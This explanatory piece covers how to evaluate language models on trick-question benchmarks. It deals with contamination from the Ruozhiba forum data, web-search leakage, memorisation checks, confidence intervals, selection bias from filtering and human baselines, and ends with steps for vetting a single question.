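FLUB and RuozhiBench take their questions from the forum Ruozhiba, which is also one of 18 sources for *COIG-CQIA*, a well-known set of about 45,000 Chinese training examples. To build the Ruozhiba portion, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) started with the forum's 500 most upvoted threads and removed plain statements, unanswerable questions and toxic posts. For each of the 240 remaining questions, people identified the trap and then prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly.

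The team trained copies of Qwen2-7B on different sources and had GPT-4o grade them on BELLE-Eval, a collection of general Chinese tasks. Without this training, the model averaged 53.7. Training on the 240 forum questions raised the average to 83.5, the highest for any source. Training on the full set raised it to 68.7.

The gain probably has little to do with logic. The model's mathematics score also rose, from 46.2 to 90.5, and 240 jokes are very unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. Qwen2-7B had not yet been trained as an assistant, so it may mainly have learned to write clear, complete replies in GPT-4's style.

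Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly* that a judge from the GPT family may also prefer that style. In a test that needs no judge, they had GPT-4 rewrite about 13,000 multiple-choice training questions in eight styles derived from the forum. Llama 3 8B scored 66.28% on the knowledge test MMLU after training on the best of the eight rewritten sets, and 66.27% after training on the original questions. But GPT-4 mostly changed the surface style and rarely captured the forum's wit, so the real posts might still help.

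Neither experiment tested whether training on the forum makes a model better at trick questions, so the size of any advantage on FLUB or RuozhiBench is unknown.

The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes collecting and labelling a broader range of Ruozhiba questions because the public versions were of poor quality. It says only that the result "could serve" as training data, though Zhai and colleagues cite it as a case of training on the forum. The pass rate on Baichuan's internal reasoning tests rose by 23 percentage points, but that figure reflects the combined effect of many changes.

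Some overlap with the benchmarks is likely. FLUB includes the joke that seven in ten people are water in disguise, and Zhu and colleagues quote the same joke in describing the forum data in COIG-CQIA. If all 240 COIG-CQIA questions were also in RuozhiBench, they would make up 35% of it. Baichuan's larger collection could cover more. Zhai and colleagues report no check for overlap.

*When Emotional Stimuli meet Prompt Designing* (2024) uses the 240 COIG-CQIA pairs as a test. A model trained on those pairs would have seen every question with its answer.

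Questions can also leak through web search. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Sonar Pro, a model that answers with web citations, correctly chose driving. But the reply Opper published also mentions "the AI car wash test", so it is poor evidence that the model could have worked out the answer alone.

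### Remembering a question or becoming suspicious

Training on trick questions can have a more useful effect than memorisation. A model may learn that odd questions deserve suspicion, which would help with questions it has never seen. It may also become too suspicious, as MACAW did after training on FalseQA. Testers can tell these effects apart by using several kinds of question:

| What the model has learned | Published trick question | New trick question | Control question |
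|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to that question | Correct | No better than before | May repeat the memorised objection if the wording is close |
| That odd questions are suspicious | Correct | Often correct | Often a false correction |
| To check the premise | Correct | Correct if it knows the facts | No correction |

The easiest way to test for memorisation is to reword a question. The forum question about running to cool down could become one about pedalling an exercise bike to stay cool. If a model spots the flaw in the original but misses the same flaw in the reworded version, it may have memorised the original wording. Testers can also check whether a model can complete the published question from memory, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles.

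New questions may be harder than the published ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove leakage. Testing an older model, trained before the published questions came out, can help check whether they are. Suppose the older model scores 60% on both sets, while a newer model scores 90% on the published set and 75% on the new one. The two sets then seem equally hard, and half of the newer model's 30-point gain on the published set doesn't carry over to the new questions.

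Testers can keep a question set private to make it last longer, but outsiders then can't check it for mistakes. Testing a model through a company's online service also still sends the questions to that company. Regularly publishing part of the set and replacing it with new questions is a reasonable compromise.

Rewriting questions can also introduce flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a trial in which three language models tried to repair questions from TruthfulQA. The share with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised questions had new flaws. These figures are rough because an automatic checker produced them, but they suggest that a reworded question needs as much checking as a new one.

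### What 100 questions can show

Even a set that no model has seen gives only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its author might have asked. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

and *p* ± 1.96 × SE is an approximate 95% interval. For 91 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points and the interval runs from about 85% to 97%.

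This formula works badly near 100%. A perfect score would have an interval of zero width, as if no further question could ever fool the model. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave green (correct) replies to 91 of BullshitBench's 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 84% to 95%. For a score of 95, it runs from 89% to 98%. The two intervals overlap, so a model that scored 95 would not clearly be better. Both intervals account only for chance in which questions are in the set, not for grading errors or the fact that one person wrote all the questions.

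Comparing the two models question by question gives a sharper answer. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, and a paired comparison removes that shared effect:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty. In practice, only the questions on which the models differ matter. A score of 95 against 91 could come from any of these splits, among others:

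| Only the 95-point model correct | Only the 91-point model correct | Both wrong | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 29% |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 42% |

The first row is like a coin landing on the same side four times in a row, which has a probability of 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. None of the splits meets the usual 5% threshold. A model that never lost a question to the other would need to win at least six to meet it. With 400 questions in the same proportions, all three splits would meet the threshold, the last one only barely.

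Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt can mislead. *evalci* (2026) warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089 reports that 11 models answered the car wash question correctly on the first run, but only five of those did so in all ten runs of a repeat test. GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of the ten runs, and GLM-4.7, which had failed the first time, did so in six.

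Asking each question *K* times and averaging reduces this part of the noise:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*.

In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeating questions can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the set. After a few repeats, adding new questions reduces the variance more than repeating the same ones again.

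The analysis has to treat ten replies to one question, or to ten rewordings of it, as one cluster, because they are not independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. KG-FPQ needs the same caution because its program generates up to six false versions of each fact. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true error about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one.

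### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Authors who want a hard benchmark often try their questions on current models and drop the ones the models get right. This makes those models look worse than they are. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 70% of the time, as GPT-5 did with the car wash question. An author who asks each question once and keeps the failures will have about 30 questions left, on which the model has scored 0%. If the author asks those 30 again, the model will get about 70% right without having changed. Real failures are usually more stable than this, but some of a later model's apparent progress may come from this way of selecting questions.

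Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that this bias always has the same direction when a panel of models selects the questions. Suppose a question stays if fewer than half of the panel solve it. One member's result affects the selection only when the other members' results leave the question one solve short of removal. The question then stays if that member fails it and goes if the member solves it. Being on the panel therefore can't raise a model's score above what it would be if an outside model had taken its place, provided the same replies are used for selection and scoring.

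Li measured the penalty using existing results for random panels of models. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, members of an eight-model panel lost about 4.1 points, compared with 0.4 on a panel of 96. On MMLU, members lost 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64. When Li scored the BigCodeBench models on replies to a different prompt format, not used in the selection, members of an eight-model panel still lost about 1.2 points. Collecting new replies after the selection therefore removes much of the penalty, but not all.

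Filtering can change the ranking too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets against each of 18 models. Their program trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and repeatedly removed the examples these classified correctly. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The ranking changed with the filtering model, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.

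Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept too many examples on which the human annotators disagreed. This is a particular danger for trick questions, because a model may "fail" a question whose premise is debatable or whose stored answer is wrong. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, deals with this by sending another group of experts the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly. It also sends them 20 that all 21 models answered correctly, since easy questions may do little to distinguish between the models.

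Some selection is reasonable, since questions that every model always gets right can't show which model is better. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a safer way to select. The researchers tried 30 random questions from each of 11 benchmarks on three models, ten times each. They used the results to choose whole benchmarks rather than individual questions, and left the trial replies out of the main analysis. Writers of trick questions could use a trial to choose promising topics, then write new questions on them. If they do filter individual questions, they should name the models they used and publish the discarded questions.

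### Obvious to whom?

Someone who has just invented a trick can't easily judge how obvious it is. Opper put the car wash question to 10,000 people through the survey company Rapidata, with the same two options and no added context, and 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than the author had expected. Sampling error is only about 0.9 percentage points, but careless clicks or an unusual mix of participants could have skewed the result much more.

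Opper concludes that GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten attempts, was about as reliable as the average person. Ten attempts are weak evidence for this, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's score runs from about 40% to 89%. The human figure, 71.5%, is the share of people who answered correctly when each was asked once, so it doesn't measure how reliably one person would answer. A person who sees that the car has to be there would probably say so every time.

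A human baseline for trick questions should use people who didn't write the questions and don't expect a trick. They should see the same wording and options as the models, with ordinary questions mixed in to show how often they see a trick where there is none. A test afterwards can show whether they knew the relevant facts. The human scores on FLUB meet only part of this standard, because the participants knew what the tasks were about.

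*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, is a useful guide to reporting human baselines. It calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. Few benchmark papers provide this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks that use images and found a human baseline in 49. Only one of these 49 stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

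### Vetting one question

A question can be bad because its stored answer is wrong, its grading is faulty, its wording is ambiguous or it tests the wrong skill, according to *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026). The six steps below check for these problems and for leakage, using the car wash question as an example. That question has no false premise but, like the altered puzzles, has a tempting wrong answer.

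1. **Write down the answer and the reason for it.** The user should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.
2. **Look for a sensible reading that makes another answer right.** The car might already be there, in which case the user should walk. Saying that the car is parked at home removes this reading, though it may also give away the trick.
3. **Write a control question.** If the user wants to collect a clean car from the same car wash, the answer is to walk. A model that has merely memorised "drive" will get this wrong.
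4. **Ask people who know nothing about the trick.** Fifty people give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if 70% answer correctly. Those who choose to walk should explain why. If they agree that they overlooked the car, the trick is fair. If they assumed it was already there, the wording needs more work.
5. **Try both questions on several models, ten times each.** If nearly all the models fail, someone else should check the stored answer. If they all succeed, the question can stay, because dropping it would bias the set against them.
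6. **Search for the question online.** The car wash question fails this step, since it is already famous and at least one model has mentioned the test in its reply.

The question is still a good illustration, but a new benchmark would need a less familiar one. In one possible question, someone wants a suit cleaned at a shop up four flights of stairs and asks whether to carry the suit up or save effort by going empty-handed. That question would have to go through the same six steps, and publishing it here has already made it less useful for a private set.
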